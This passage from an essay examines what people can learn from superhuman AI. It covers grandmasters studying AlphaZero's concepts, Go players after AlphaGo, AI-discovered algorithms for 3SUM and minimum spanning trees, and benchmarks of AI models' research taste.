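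This measures novelty only indirectly, because a plan could score highly for arising in positions that people rarely reach, even if a grandmaster would recognise it at once. The researchers looked in late layers partly because AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions there than human games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer). *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in another strong chess network, where human concepts could be read with up to 85% accuracy from early layers but only 50 to 65% from deeper ones. This fits the idea that the deeper layers use concepts of their own, but a human concept could also be harder to read there because the network has finished using it.

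### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four players were current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then reviewed the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

| Player | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
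|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The journal prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but the percentages it gives fit only 16.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. For 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less certain than reported. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

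Unlike the student networks, the players had no comparison group that trained on random positions. They may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have noticed that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves and begun to look for those. Schut and colleagues doubt that the second possibility explains much, because players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. A second group of equally strong players who studied random positions would help settle this, but very few players are that strong.

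An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reports that some players named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. In those cases, the players could already see the idea but misjudged its value. Studying AlphaZero's lines could therefore raise a player's score by correcting such misjudgements, without teaching a new concept.

### What the players could put into words

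In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it further, to g5, so that Black attacks it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn now stands on h6 and the king behind it is less safe. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at 6 together, and still have the better position, whereas without the pawn on h6 White would have a losing position.

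In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and later offers a pawn beside its own king. The player explained well how the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and prepares the pawn move, which the player called "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

Saying what the two positions have in common is much harder, because the method gives only a direction and a set of examples. The researchers suggest that the concept is about using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but they warn that this may not capture it fully. They also found links to the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, which narrow the topic but don't define the idea. This difficulty fits Simon's account of chess skill as recognition, in which players can learn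 to recognise a pattern and respond to it without being able to define it.

Teaching of this kind also doesn't require a faithful explanation. The players saw positions and moves, and could learn something useful from them even if AlphaZero doesn't use these directions when it chooses a move. Patching could show whether AlphaZero uses them, as it did for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero.

### Go after AlphaGo

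Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A strong program compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move it would have chosen. Players made significantly better moves after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became better.

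The data cover far more players and games than the chess study, but they don't show as clearly what the players learned. A player may have copied a move from a program even if the move is new to human play. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found the largest improvement early in the game, the part that players can most easily prepare at home and memorise. The novelty that Shin and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with both understanding and imitation. Professionals also generally gained access to the programs at around the same time, so researchers had to rely mainly on comparing play before and after that point.

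### Proofs that nobody has to take on trust

In mathematics, the machine's answer can be a proof, which shows how its conclusion follows regardless of the process that produced it. If the proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer can check every inference. Duede distinguishes discovering a result from justifying it, and here the two are almost completely separate. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

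*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. One of the problems it solves, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list 8, −3, 5, −11, 7, −5, the answer is yes, because 8 − 3 − 5 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² operations for n numbers, and researchers in a branch of complexity theory had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. It also lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map.

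The saving on a list of a million numbers is only about 1%, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because it refutes two central assumptions of the field and because of the idea behind it.

The idea is easier to see in another problem. Suppose each of N shoppers has bought some of D products, and we want to know how many products certain pairs of shoppers have in common. Comparing one pair takes about D operations. Fast matrix multiplication takes only about one operation per pair, but it has to compute the result for all N² pairs. Claude's algorithm modifies a fast multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations that contribute only to unwanted pairs.

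With 100 products and a tenth of the pairs wanted, the costs compare roughly as follows, again ignoring constant factors:

- comparing the wanted pairs one by one: 10 × N²
- computing all the pairs: N²
- computing all the pairs but leaving out unneeded operations: N² / 100^0.063, or about 0.75 × N²

(The guarantee in the last line requires an enormous number of shoppers, at least 100¹⁸.)

Other researchers had already shown how to translate 3SUM into a problem of this kind, in order to argue that the shoppers' problem must be hard because 3SUM seemed hard. The same translation now turns a fast method for the shoppers' problem into a fast method for 3SUM.

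Alman and Vassilevska Williams say their part was to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend the algorithm, work out further consequences, and make the presentation accessible. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

In a second case from 2026, people again took over after the discovery. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* in November. The task is to connect a set of points using links with the lowest total weight. If links A–B, B–C and A–C have weights 1, 2 and 3, the best network uses the first two. Computer scientists already knew how to check whether a proposed network was the best in time proportional to the number of links, and how to find the best network that quickly using random choices. Finding it equally fast without random choices had been an open problem for decades.

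In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song's account of how they got their result. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified, simplified and clarified the result. Aaronson says that using AI in this way has become standard.

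### Checking a proof and understanding it

A mathematician can know that a proof is correct and still not know which of its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Mathematicians argued about this after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought the controversy came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. A long computer check didn't give them that understanding.

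Alman and Vassilevska Williams give a reason why the new algorithm works. Leaving out operations helps only if many of them each contribute to few results. If every operation contributed to every pair of shoppers, a program could leave out none of them. They had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, and they say that most known multiplication methods don't suit this approach. Coppersmith's method relies on an identity by Arnold Schönhage that has the right structure. A reader who understands this can ask which other methods have that structure.

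This explains the mathematics but not why Claude tried Schönhage's identity. Claude might have worked through a long list of identities or recognised at once that this one was suitable, and the finished proof could be the same in both cases. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the algorithm, but someone who hopes to find the next one would like to know whether to search widely or look for a particular feature. A record of the failed attempts would help with that, and examining the model's activations during the search might too, but a formal check of the proof would not.

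The best evidence that people have understood an idea is that they can use it on a problem they haven't seen solved. The new puzzles tested this in chess, and extending a result can test it in mathematics. Alman and Vassilevska Williams derived faster algorithms for many other problems and extended the results from whole numbers to real numbers. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month as their paper, so others soon had the idea in a form they could rework. Alman and Vassilevska Williams regard the result as "a great success for fine-grained complexity", their own field, even though it refutes two of the field's main hypotheses. Their colleagues had spent years proving connections between problems, and those connections made one algorithm useful for so many of them.

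However, follow-up work is becoming a less reliable sign of human understanding. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cites the spanning tree algorithm only days after it appeared, and its acknowledgements credit two AI models with helping to write the paper. When AI contributes to the later papers as well as the first one, more extensions don't show how much any person has learned. To find out, someone would have to test the researchers on a new problem without a model, much as Schut and colleagues tested the chess players.

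The chess players learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves without anyone stating the idea behind them. Readers of a proof, by contrast, can see every inference and may still miss the idea. But in both chess and mathematics, people can test an answer without knowing how the machine found it, so a learner who has misunderstood can find out quickly and try again.

### Choosing which experiment to run

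A researcher choosing the next experiment can't check the choice in this way. The result arrives only after the experiment has used time and money, and it doesn't show what the rejected experiments would have found.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models make such choices. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate fixed model programs and runs it, and the first model reads the report and decides what to do next. Each attempt can use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

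compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs / processor hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's average multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Based on that record, a laboratory could reasonably let it choose experiments of this kind without knowing how it chooses.

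The record depends on having a clear score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to ordinary research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

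It is also unclear what a person could learn from the models' choices. The researchers classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The better models mostly combined known methods, and sometimes modified one. Their advantage may therefore lie in many small judgements about which combination to try next, and such judgements are hard to sum up as a concept. People should probably not imitate Claude Fable 5.1 in rarely repeating an experiment to check the result. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

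Teaching people would require a set of examples with known answers and a second set to test them on, as the chess players had. TasteVal comes close to this. Jaffe and Sherburn collected 1,173 experiments with known scores and asked models to predict each score from the description and the earlier results. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. People could study some of these experiments alongside a good model's predictions and then try to predict the scores of the rest. A control group could study the same experiments without the predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private, so they would probably have to run such a study themselves.

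Even this would leave out the choice of which problem to work on, which TasteVal doesn't measure. It is also much less clear which choices are right. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, after discussion, and still estimated that people agree with one another just 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' proposals with the work that research communities published a year later. The models came close on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a proposal that nobody took up may have been better than the ones people pursued. Someone learning a model's taste in problems would have to rely on answers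 that experts dispute, or wait years to see which problems were worth the effort.
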